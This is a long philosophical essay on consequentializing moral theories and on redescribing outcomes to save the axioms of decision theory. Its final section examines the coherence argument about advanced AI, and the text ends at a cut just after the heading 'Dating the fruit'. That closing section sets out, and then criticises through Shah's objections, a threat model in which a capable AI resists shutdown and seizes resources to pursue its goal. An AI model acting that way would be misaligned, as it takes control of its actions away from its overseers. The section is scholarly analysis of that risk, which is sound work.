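The most common objection to premise 2 is that a moral theory should explain its verdicts as well as deliver them. Suppose Abe could stop two other people from breaking their promises by breaking his own. According to the earnest consequentializer, it is wrong for Abe to break his promise because he ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. Critics think this explanation is backwards, and that he ought to prefer that outcome because breaking the promise would be wrong. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross likewise argued early in the twentieth century that if broken promises are bad, that is only because it is wrong to break a promise.

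Portmore replies that the critics have the order wrong. Whether an act is permissible depends on our reasons for and against it, and he thinks those reasons come from our reasons for preferring one outcome to another. When we act intentionally we always have an aim, even if it is only to do the thing itself, as when someone runs for the sake of running. He thinks it would be odd if we were forbidden to do what best achieved the aims we ought to have.

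Stephen Emet and Christopher Howard have a different complaint, that consequentializing gives the wrong reason for the verdict. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard thinks killing the sixth person is wrong because their value rules out using them as a mere means. He argues that the consequentializer has to appeal instead to a self-indulgent preference for not killing anyone yourself.

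Portmore can answer that the explanation starts with the victim but has more steps. The victim's value gives you a duty to respect them. Because of this duty, you ought to prefer the outcome in which you do not use them as a means. That outcome therefore ranks higher for you, and that ranking makes the killing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Portmore and calls Howard's reasoning fallacious, because a reason can come from the victim and still reach you through a preference, just as water can come from a mountain spring and still reach a town through a reservoir.

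This reply shows that the longer explanation is possible, but not that we need the extra steps. If respect for the victim already rules out the killing, it is unclear what the ranking adds. But Portmore and his critics both think there is a fact about which explanation is right, and Dreier's second premise implies there is no such fact.

Two explanations that lead to the same verdict in every case can still differ, because they may lead to different verdicts if people change their minds about something else. In the encyclopedia's example, two people agree that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness. One thinks this is because a perfectly good God wills it, while the other thinks that only the outcome matters. Suppose both become convinced that God actually wills us to torture children for fun. The first would have to conclude that torturing them is right, and the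 second would not.

### Rewriting in the other direction

If rewriting a theory in consequentialist form were evidence for consequentialism, rewriting utilitarianism in Kantian form, which is just as easy, would be evidence for Kantianism. On one reading, Kantians hold that an act is right because it shows proper respect for humanity. To "Kantianize" utilitarianism, we only have to add that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. The resulting theory gives utilitarian verdicts with a Kantian explanation. The same method works for any two theories, provided that the features they treat as fundamental could coincide. We could rewrite Kant's theory as a theory about obeying God by adding that God wills us to respect humanity.

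In *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, Hurley reverses Dreier's method to turn consequentialist theories into deontological ones. He counts whatever makes outcomes better or worse as a reason for or against acts. Rational egoists, for example, say you ought to produce the outcome best for you. In the deontologized version, you ought to perform the act you have the best reasons to perform, and the best reason to perform an act is that it produces the outcome best for you.

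He also thinks consequentialism gets its appeal from an idea that everyone can accept. The idea, which is hard to deny, is that we may always do what is best. This could mean that we may always perform the best act or that we may always bring about the best outcome, and deontologists accept only the first claim. When Abe keeps his promise, the result may be worse for Abe and worse overall. An evaluator-relative consequentialist has to say that this result is still best "relative to" Abe, a notion that Mark Schroeder says he does not understand. It is more natural to say that keeping the promise is the best thing for Abe to do. We could then rank its outcome first on that basis, but Hurley calls such a ranking an "explanatory fifth wheel".

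Benjamin Sachs calls consequentializing a double-edged sword. Suppose Portmore shows that Abe ought to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise. A deontologist can accept this and still hold that the promise binds Abe for some other reason. The deontologist can also agree that Abe may always bring about the outcome he ought to prefer, so whatever makes that idea attractive is available to both sides.

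Portmore replies that the attractive idea includes an explanation: acts are right or wrong because of what we ought to prefer. Deontologists cannot adopt this explanation. But his reply then depends on whether the explanation is correct, and showing that a ranking can reproduce the deontologist's verdicts does not support it.

Dreier can accept all of this, since he thinks the different versions are one theory. Schroeder notes that Dreier then needs a practical reason to prefer the consequentialist version. Dreier's reason is that it makes theories easier to compare.

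### Two senses of bringing about an outcome

*Against The Tyranny of Outcomes* extends Hurley's criticism from ethics to theories of desire, action and rational choice. Hurley thinks much of the appeal of outcome-centred theories comes from confusing two senses of "bring about". If you tell someone the truth out of respect, you bring it about that you told them the truth out of respect. Every successful act brings about an outcome in this sense, which he calls constitutive. In the rationalizing sense, you bring about an outcome only if you act in order to produce it and its value is your reason for acting. The fact that every successful act has an outcome in the constitutive sense does not show that anyone ever acts for the sake of one.

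Hurley finds the same slide in the usual account of desire, on which wanting to go for a walk is really wanting it to be the case that you go for a walk. He thinks it also distorts how we understand social practices. A single vote almost never changes the result of an election, so people who care only about results have almost no reason to vote. Hurley, following Elizabeth Anderson, thinks we often have a reason to vote anyway, which is to do our fair share in a democracy. Many legal scholars now explain the law of wrongful injury by its benefits to society, such as deterring accidents. Hurley objects that this leaves out the law's apparent purpose, which is to let victims hold the people who wronged them to account.

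A rational choice theorist could reply that "I did my share" is part of the outcome of voting, and assign it a high utility. This may be enough to predict who will vote. But if doing my share is valuable only because I already had a reason to do it, the utility records that reason without explaining it.

Hurley also makes the stronger claim that the theories of Kant and Aristotle can't be consequentialized at all. He mentions Derek Parfit's example of a gangster who pays for his coffee purely out of self-interest. A consequentialist who looks only at what the gangster does will say he acts rightly, which is the wrong verdict if acting rightly also requires acting for good reasons. Hurley argues that a consequentialist who leaves out such reasons fails to match the original theory, and that one who includes them no longer has a substantive alternative to it. His conclusion depends on counting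 a person's reasons as part of what a verdict is about, which many consequentialists would refuse to do.

### Separating verdicts from reasons

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a way to write down a theory's verdicts and its reasons separately. The verdicts are a list of the permissible options in every situation. The reasons have two parts: which properties of the options matter in each situation, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let $K$ be a situation, $[K]$ the options available in it, and $N(x,K)$ the set of relevant properties that option $x$ has there. If $\trianglerighteq$ means "outweighs or ties with", the permissible options are

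$$R(K) = \{x \in [K] : N(x,K) \trianglerighteq N(y,K) \text{ for every } y \in [K]\}.$$

In other words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties at least match those of every alternative.

They use an example from Sen to show how this differs from ranking the options. At a dinner party, it is rude to take the biggest slice of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small slice, you may take the medium or the small one. If the big slice has gone, you may take only the small one. No fixed ranking gives both verdicts, as with the rule that an act need only be good enough. But we can explain both by saying politeness matters. Taking the medium slice is polite when there is a bigger one and impolite when there is not.

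The same method applies to a case from Bernard Williams. A captain is about to kill ten innocent people, but will spare nine if Jim kills one. Suppose two properties matter, the number of deaths and whether the chooser does the killing, and the second always outweighs the first. Jim must then refuse, and the captain must not kill the ten. Sen's approach would give Jim and the captain separate rankings of outcomes. This method applies one set of reasons to both, because whether an option involves a killing by the chooser depends on who is choosing.

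Dietrich and List reserve the word "consequentialist" for theories in which the only properties that matter are those an option has in every situation. By this definition, the politeness rule is not consequentialist. Someone who wanted to make it consequentialist could describe the options more finely, so that "the medium slice when there is a big one" and "the medium slice when there is not" are different options. Each option then occurs in only one situation, and a ranking can reproduce any set of verdicts. Dietrich and List call such a ranking completely uninformative because it only restates the verdicts.

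Their own method has the same weakness. If "being this option in this situation" counts as a relevant property, they can supply reasons for any set of verdicts, so they have to decide which properties are admissible before they ask whether a theory fits. Describing options in somewhat finer detail is clearly reasonable. As Schwarz points out, real people care whether it would be polite to take a biscuit, and politeness is not an intrinsic property of the biscuit.

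Even with a sensible list of properties, theories may give the same verdicts for different reasons. Dietrich and List describe two versions of egoism. In the first, Ann's welfare matters when Ann chooses, and Ben's matters when Ben chooses. In the second, the chooser's own welfare matters, whoever is choosing. Both versions give the same verdicts about what each person should do. Yet only the first is consequentialist by the definition above, because how well an option turns out for Ann does not depend on who is choosing, while how well it turns out for the chooser does. The verdicts therefore do not determine whether egoism is consequentialist, though they do determine this for the politeness rule, provided that nobody adds contrived properties to the list.

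Dietrich and List compare moral theories that give the same verdicts to scientific theories that predict all the same observations, a problem W. V. Quine made famous. Instrumentalists think the choice between such scientific theories matters little, because a theory's purpose is to fit what we observe. Realists think at most one of them is true. Dreier's position resembles the instrumentalist's, but Dietrich and List think anyone who cares about moral reasons should side with the realist.

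### From moral theories to machines

The engineer and the colleague from the opening example face the same choice. Once the colleague scores only whether the current act is a lie, they agree about what the AI assistant would do in every possible case. If only the acts matter, "it pursues an outcome" and "it follows a rule" are two notations for one claim, as Dreier would say, and the engineer and the colleague can use whichever is more convenient.

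If the engineer and the colleague want to know why the assistant tells the truth, one of them may be wrong. The assistant brings about an outcome in Hurley's constitutive sense when it tells the truth, but so does anything that acts, including a thermostat. The colleague needs something closer to Hurley's rationalizing sense, in which the assistant tells the truth because of how it ranks the outcomes. Even a long list of the assistant's acts could not establish this, because the engineer would predict the same acts.

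The engineers are asking what causes the assistant's behaviour, and they may be able to find out by examining or altering the machine. Moral philosophers have no comparable experiment to show whether broken promises are bad because they are wrong or wrong because they are bad. If the assistant chooses its words by comparing scores for the available options, reversing the scores should make it lie whenever it can. An assistant that only checks each sentence against what it represents as true has no such scores to reverse.

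## How decision theorists redescribe outcomes to save their axioms

When someone's choices violate an axiom of expected utility theory, a decision theorist can conclude that the person is irrational or that the axiom is wrong. Many philosophers instead fault the description of the outcomes, and count the person's manners, fears and regrets as part of the outcome so that the axioms hold. Consequentializers similarly count an act as part of its outcome so that a ranking of outcomes gives the right moral verdicts.

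Redescribing outcomes is not odd in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about a person's situation that matters to that person. But a theorist can nearly always think of some fact that would make a violation of an axiom disappear if it mattered to the person.

### The polite guest

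Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we cannot tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something besides the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest is too polite to take the largest slice of cake. The guest takes the 80-gram slice when the plate holds slices of 60, 80 and 100 grams, but takes the 60-gram slice when the plate holds only the 60-gram and 80-gram ones.

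These choices violate property α, also called Chernoff's condition, which requires that if you choose an option from a menu, you also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest chooses the 80-gram slice from three slices but not from two. No fixed ranking of the slices fits both choices, so no utility function over slices does either.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) discusses two ways to remove the violation. One is to include what the guest leaves for other people in the description of each outcome. Taking 80 grams and leaving only a 60-gram slice is then a different outcome from taking 80 grams and leaving slices of 60 and 100. The two plates then share no outcomes, so property α, which compares a menu with a smaller menu drawn from it, does not apply to them.

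We could instead describe each slice by its rank, so that the guest takes "the second-largest slice" both times. Property α does apply here, although Baccelli and Mongin think it does not. The plate of two offers the largest and second-largest slices, and the plate of three adds the smallest. Since the guest takes the second-largest of three, property α requires the guest to take the second-largest of two, and taking the largest would violate it. So an axiom can keep its content after a redescription, as long as the same outcomes appear on more than one menu.

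In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays away if the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. This also violates property α, but Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that only the guest's criterion depends on the menu, because nobody can tell which slice is the largest without looking at the whole plate. The woman's criterion is to avoid homes where people take cocaine, and the longer menu just gives her information about whether this is one.

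Ordinary expected utility theory can handle that. Suppose she values tea in an ordinary home at 10, staying away at 0, and tea in a home with cocaine at −20, and at first thinks there is a 10% chance of cocaine. Accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Once the host mentions cocaine, that falls to −20, so she stays away.

For cases like the guest's, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest treating the same option on two menus as two outcomes only when the person's criterion distinguishes them. Suppose a polite person never takes the last fruit of its kind. For them, taking the only apple on a tray is a different outcome from taking one of two apples. But taking one of two apples is the same outcome whether the tray also holds three pears or five, so if they take an apple from the fuller tray, they must also take one from the other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that this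 supports Sen, because we have to know the criterion before we apply the condition.

### The Allais paradox

Gambles cause a similar problem. In 1953 the French economist Allais described two choices between lotteries with prizes in millions of francs. Philosophers often present these lotteries as draws from an urn of 100 numbered balls.

| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
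| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought that a reasonable person could choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a fortune, while B carries a 1% chance of getting nothing. C and D will both probably pay nothing, so the person may as well choose D for its larger prize.

No utility function over sums of money fits these choices. An expected-utility maximiser chooses A over B only if

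$$u(100) > 0.89\,u(100) + 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

If we subtract $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides of the comparison between C and D, we get the same inequality, so the maximiser also chooses C over D. The table shows that A pays the same as B on balls 12 to 100, and C pays the same as D, so each choice depends only on the other eleven balls. On those balls, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. The independence axiom and the statistician Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", a close relative for gambles on events, both require people to ignore what two gambles have in common.

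The redescription changes one entry in the table. Someone who chooses B and draws ball 11 knows that A would certainly have paid 100 million, so the outcome is "nothing, with regret". Someone who chooses D and draws ball 11 was likely to get nothing anyway, so the outcome is just "nothing". Suppose nothing is worth 0, 100 million is worth 1, 500 million is worth 2, and nothing with regret is worth −10. Then A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.99, while C has 0.11 and D has 0.20. An expected-utility maximiser therefore chooses A over B and D over C, as Allais recommended.

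Baccelli and Mongin quote two early complaints about this strategy. Howard Raiffa wrote in 1968 that its flexibility has a drawback: "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in 1975 that if nothing constrains how we interpret the outcomes, we can always make them satisfy the axioms, and then "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

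### Broome's Maurice

The philosopher John Broome showed how easily this happens with transitivity through the example of a man named Maurice, which Filipović (2024) retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him rather than cowardly.

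Maurice's preferences go round in a circle, but they make some sense. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. He then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward.

If Maurice may redescribe his outcomes this way, it is hard to see who may not. Filipović describes an investor named Herb who wants only a high return. Because of peculiar feelings about each pairing, Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His preferences become transitive if we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which he ranks first, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which he ranks last. Any circle of preferences can be removed in the same way, so no set of choices between pairs of options could violate transitivity.

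Broome used this against moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself and that people are irrational only if their preferences are inconsistent with each other. If redescription can make any preferences consistent, moderate Humeans have to accept every pattern of choice as rational.

Splitting outcomes also weakens the money pump as an argument for transitivity. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and then a little more to stay at home. A trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again, and he pays for it so as not to be a coward. He ends up with his original trip and less money, although his redescribed preferences are transitive. Broome thinks the trader is unfair to Maurice, because the last offer turns staying at home into an act of cowardice. He compares it to stealing someone's shirt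 and selling it back to them. Filipović replies that the trader has no special knowledge and only makes offers that Maurice is glad to accept.

Filipović concludes that money pumps can support transitivity only for outcomes that people can trade. If the outcomes are trips, the pump works on Maurice, but he looks like a reasonable exception to transitivity. If the outcomes also include cowardice, his preferences are transitive, but that does not protect him from losing money.

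### Three principles for telling outcomes apart

Several philosophers have tried to limit redescription with a rule about when two outcomes count as different. Baccelli and Mongin review three such rules, using Lara Buchak's classification.

Broome's rule is to distinguish two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice arguably makes staying at home worse, so we may count Maurice's "home" as two different outcomes. But Fiat shares do not pay less because Volkswagen shares are also on offer, so we must count Herb's "Fiat" as one outcome, and Herb violates transitivity. The rule makes transitivity testable, provided that we settle what is worth caring about before we look at the choices. That requires a theory of value, and moderate Humeans think no such theory exists.

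It is also hard to say what such a theory would allow. Filipović imagines that Maurice chooses the mountains because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home", it is unclear why Herb's feelings about Volkswagen are not. James Dreier also objects that a good reason for someone's choices may not be that person's reason. A guest who knows nothing about manners might choose the same slices as the polite guest, so the fact that politeness would justify the choices does not show that the guest was polite.

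In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz objects that Broome's rule misdescribes people with unreasonable desires. Suppose rationality requires you to be indifferent between two things, but you prefer one and would pay to get it. Under Broome's rule, your utility function has to give them the same value, so paying violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks it is more natural to say that you are pursuing your desires perfectly well but the desires are irrational.

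Buchak draws from Dreier's work the rule that we should distinguish two outcomes if and only if the person prefers one to the other. If our only evidence of these preferences is the choices we are trying to make consistent, the rule excludes no redescription, so Dreier looks for other evidence. If Maurice ranks staying at home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, transitivity requires him to rank staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never make that choice, because turning down mountaineering makes staying at home cowardly. But he can imagine the choice without the cowardice and tell us which option he would prefer. If he says he would still go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive.

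So Dreier's rule makes transitivity testable if people can answer such questions reliably. Baccelli and Mongin think people can in simple cases, but doubt it would help to ask someone who chose A and D whether the zero on ball 11 is really two different outcomes. The person may not understand the question. Even someone who does may agree that the outcomes differ but not rank them as the theorist expects, or may fear regret in a way that does not correspond to any particular entry in the table.

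Filipović objects that Herb can pass Dreier's test. Herb may sincerely say that he would prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen, and his choices would still seem just as circular. This is a serious problem if we want to use the axioms to judge who is rational, but it matters less if we only want to know what Herb cares about, because he could have given a different answer and failed the test.

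Buchak finds the last rule in the work of Philip Pettit, who thinks people desire things for their properties. On this rule, two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in some property the person desires or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it adds anything to the rule about actual preferences, because the properties people desire are their reasons for having those preferences, and we would look for the same evidence of both. But the same property can at least occur in many situations, so we can test for the desire in a new one. If Maurice wants to avoid cowardice, we can offer him a parachute jump and see whether he refuses.

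This gives the axioms content only if the list of properties is limited. Otherwise Herb can say that "on offer alongside Volkswagen" is a property he dislikes. We might exclude properties that merely mention the alternatives, but Filipović thinks Herb could easily get round this. Herb might say that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, which occurs to him only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen.

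Filipović also discusses a reply to Broome by Mamou, who thinks the problem does not belong to decision theory. A decision theorist assumes from the start that the description of the outcomes includes everything relevant to the person, and then asks whether the preferences are consistent. Deciding which description is right requires a separate theory. Fixing the description first prevents people from changing it after they have seen the result. But Herb could include the alternatives in his description from the start, so the separate theory would have to rule out that description, and nobody has yet supplied such a theory.

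Filipović sees the same difficulty in every proposal. If the person's own interests determine what counts as an outcome, almost any preferences count as consistent. If something else does, we need a further theory of what people may reasonably care about, and rationality then requires more than consistency. Filipović would rather keep outcomes coarse and give up the claim that rationality always requires transitive preferences. An outcome would then be something a person can choose and get regardless of the alternatives. It could still include some history, because $100 you stole differs from $100 someone gave you, whatever else you could have had. On this view Maurice's preferences are intransitive, but if he finds all three holidays acceptable and takes the first one offered, he won't keep switching between them.

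### Axioms that hold because they do not apply

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules for when two outcomes count as different miss the main weaknesses of redescription. One weakness is that theorists often leave the redescription incomplete. The redescription of the Allais choices adds regret to the outcome of drawing ball 11, but a person who chooses A and draws ball 5 may also regret missing out on 500 million.

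A more basic problem is that the redescription protects the axiom without explaining the choices. Once the zero in B and the zero in D are different outcomes, independence no longer connects the choice between A and B with the choice between C and D. It allows a person to choose A and D, but it would also allow any other combination, including B and C if the person enjoyed regret. Baccelli and Mongin say that an axiom in this position holds vacuously. In the same way, the rule "everyone who arrives late must apologise" holds at a party where nobody is late. Their complaint is that the axiom does not apply to these particular choices, which is narrower than Tversky's complaint that the whole theory fits any choices.

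They also want the redescribed theory to imply the person's puzzling preferences, given some of the person's other preferences. To test whether it does, they develop each redescription into a proper theory and work out what follows.

The polite guest can be described with a theory by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a norm forbids certain options on each menu and property α applies only to the permitted ones. For Sen's two plates, α holds vacuously, because the norm forbids the 80-gram slice on the smaller plate. But the theory makes predictions about other plates. Suppose a plate has slices of 60, 80, 100 and 120 grams, and the guest takes the 100-gram slice. If we remove the 60-gram slice, the norm still permits the 80- and 100-gram slices, so α requires the guest to take the 100-gram slice again. Baccelli and Mongin's complaint is fair for Sen's two plates, but it does not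 show that the theory is compatible with everything a guest might do.

The Allais choices are harder to reconcile with the axioms. A simple theory of regret compares each prize with what the other gamble would have paid on the same ball, and selects the gamble with the smaller maximum regret. On balls 1 to 10, someone who chose A regrets the difference between 500 million and 100 million. On ball 11, someone who chose B regrets the difference between 100 million and nothing. The regrets for C and D are the same on the same balls, so the theory no longer provides a contrast between "nothing, with regret" and "nothing", and anyone who chooses A to avoid regret must also choose C.

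In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) reach a similar conclusion by dividing the draw into two stages. In the first, the person learns whether the ball is one of the first eleven. If it is, B and D both offer ten chances in eleven of 500 million and one chance in eleven of nothing. Either way, the gamble the person turned down would now pay 100 million, so it is hard to see why getting nothing should feel worse after choosing B than after choosing D.

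Disappointment works better than regret, because it compares a prize with what the same gamble might have paid. The average prize is 139 million for B and 50 million for D, so getting nothing from B is a bigger disappointment. Suppose, using the same utilities for money as before, that a shortfall of more than 100 million below the average costs 10 and smaller shortfalls cost almost nothing. The four gambles then have practically the same values as in the regret example, and the person chooses A and D. (Baccelli and Mongin compare the gambles by their worst results, but this would favour C over D, because nothing falls only 11 million short of C's average.)

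They conclude that the theorist has to choose between keeping the sure-thing principle and producing Allais's choices. The theory of regret keeps the principle but does not produce the choices, while the theory of disappointment produces the choices but violates the principle. A defender of redescription could reply that the disappointed person does maximise expected utility, over outcomes that consist of a prize and a shortfall. This reply has some force, because we calculate the shortfall from the gamble and cannot adjust it to fit the choice. But the axioms also cover lotteries over these new outcomes, and some of those lotteries are impossible. Nobody can be certain of getting nothing and falling 139 million short of the average, because a gamble that is certain to pay nothing has an average payoff of zero. So we would again have to ask people about choices they could never face.

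Baccelli and Mongin find one case in which redescription nearly meets their demand. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which may be black or yellow. Daniel Ellsberg thought it reasonable to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. The solution is to separate uncertainty about the urn's contents from uncertainty about which ball comes out.

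Suppose the person thinks that zero, one and two black balls are equally likely, and judges a bet by the average of the square roots of its possible chances of winning. Red always has a chance of 1/3, which scores 0.58. Black has a chance of 0, 1/3 or 2/3, which averages 0.46. "Black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. The formula produces Ellsberg's choices, but it departs from ordinary expected utility theory and explains the choices mostly by redescribing the uncertainty rather than the prizes.

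Schwarz thinks the dispute is largely verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they need utilities over goods or money, and Allais's choices are a problem for them. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals given one's beliefs, so their utilities cover everything a person cares about. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits the philosophers' theory, and thinks it should, since we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in just that way. To get predictions, he suggests keeping the rule of maximising expected utility and restricting the utility function. This concedes Tversky's complaint, since the rule predicts nothing without some claim about what people want.

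### Utilities and real desires

If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms under a description that everybody accepts, a representation theorem provides a utility function that represents those preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorem does not show what the person wants. A utility function can represent someone's preferences even if nothing in their mind corresponds to it.

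They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his dispositions to act unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still chooses whatever keeps her safe. The theorem takes into account only his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, so it assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer describe what he wants.

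Someone who thinks desires are just dispositions to act will deny that this could happen. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this view is a further assumption about how desires relate to choices, which the theorem does not supply. If the assumption is empirical, they think the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though they save $10 either way. Psychologists have found many such patterns, and rival theories predict them better than expected utility theory does.

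We could save the theory by supposing that these shoppers take a special pleasure in large percentage discounts. Some of them may, but if we add a new desire whenever a habit, a bias or a moment of temptation affects a choice, utility becomes what Meacham and Weisberg call the "residue of preference", whatever is left once we have allowed for a person's beliefs. We could also define a person's utilities as the numbers that the theorem produces. Everyone who has utilities would then maximise expected utility by definition, but we would still not know whether those numbers had anything to do with what the person wants.

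## The coherence argument about advanced AI and the charge that it is empty

Some AI researchers have used the axioms of expected utility theory, which economists and philosophers apply to people, to predict the behaviour of machines that did not yet exist. Without knowing how an advanced AI would work or what goals it would have, they hoped to show that it would maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would keep needlessly giving up things it valued.

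The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He started from systems that seek goals and argued that they would try to improve themselves, which would lead them to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a talk on the paper, transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gave the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. Whenever it acts, it has to decide how much each game matters, and a utility function specifies this. Omohundro thought that a system whose preferences fit no utility function would waste resources, as an agent with circular preferences about fruit does in a money pump.

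Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote Arbital's introduction to expected utility, extended the argument to inconsistencies that are harder to spot. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges fits her trades. If one did, she could not have ended up with fewer apples and no more oranges.

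Yudkowsky illustrates the independence axiom with a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a switch selects between the first two options, and a coin toss decides whether you get to play. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, that setting gives you a 50% chance of $1 million, so you pay a penny to switch to a 45% chance of $5 million. If you win the toss, you pay another penny to switch back to the certain million, which you could have had for free by leaving the switch alone. If you lose the toss, you have still wasted a penny.

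He concluded that if we cannot see an advanced AI going in circles like this, we should by default expect it to look to us roughly like an expected-utility maximiser. He did not think it would be perfectly consistent, because that would take too much computation. But if its mistakes are too subtle for us to notice, we cannot count on them. We can combine these ideas with the worry about AI risk as follows:

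1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, some series of choices that each look good to the agent will leave it with a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will avoid sure losses.
3. So it will act as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues a goal, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the agent off.
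5. So a sufficiently capable AI will seek resources and resist shutdown, which could be catastrophic if its goal differs even slightly from what people want.

### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts for the sake of argument that advanced AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he argues that this tells us nothing about whether it will pursue goals. Take any policy. For each history $h$ and action $a$, let

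$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and add up the scores over time. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no agent can score more than that. An agent that does anything else scores 0 at that step. The policy therefore maximises utility, and chance events make no difference, because the policy scores 1 however they turn out.

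For example, the machine that turns a lamp on or off after each red or green signal could receive 2,046 strings of signals in ten minutes. For each string, Shah's function gives 1 to the setting the machine would choose and 0 to the other. We could do this for any machine, because the utilities just copy its policy.

The construction needs a small repair because an agent might score more by breaking the policy once, as pointed out by a commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same idea. Suppose the policy is to work for two minutes, shut down in the third and, if still running, carry on working. An agent that follows the policy scores 3. An agent that skips the shutdown and works for another ten minutes scores 2 + 0 + 10 = 12. The repair is to give the agent 0 for every step after its first departure from the policy, so that skipping the shutdown scores only 2. If the agent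 can never stop running, the original version also works. According to another comment under the post, the philosopher James Dreier made the same technical point about human preferences in 1996.

Shah gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent with a randomly generated policy. Each maximises expected utility for some utility function, but none seems to have a goal. Nobody can exploit them, because they aren't trying to keep anything.

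One reader objected that a twitching robot could be dangerous, because if it wanted to twitch as much as possible, it might seize resources to avoid ever breaking down. Shah's robot, however, could be a random number generator connected to some motors, and it does nothing to prevent a breakdown. If it does break, the function that fits its behaviour gives 1 to breaking at that moment. The two robots could make the same movements for years and behave differently only when someone tried to unplug them.

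*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), a reply to Shah, accepts this reasoning but argues that it leaves out an important connection between coherence and goals.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, so we can't dismiss the example by saying that only intelligent systems are dangerous. The robot could contain an excellent model of the world, and of how to change it, without using that model to choose its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then our reason for expecting AI to have goals is a fact about the people who build it, which no theorem about preferences establishes.

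Shah also questions why a slightly wrong utility function should lead to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and by mistake gives 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe. That error leads only to a sore toe. People who worry about slightly wrong utility functions usually have in mind functions that get some broad concept wrong, such as what makes a human life go well, and those functions already describe goals.

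In a comment under the post, Shah asks readers to imagine a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything perfectly. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too. But most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't apply in that world, because they concern lotteries. The remaining axioms require only that the AI rank outcomes consistently, and it would be very surprising if we could infer from this alone that it would take over the world.

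He suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to shorten the description of an agent's choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so listing the agent's choice from each pair takes 45 entries. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. Lotteries over the outcomes form infinitely many pairs, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten utilities are enough to describe its choices. By this standard, the function for the lamp machine fails because it needs a separate entry for each of the 2,046 strings, just as the policy does.

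### Dating the fruit

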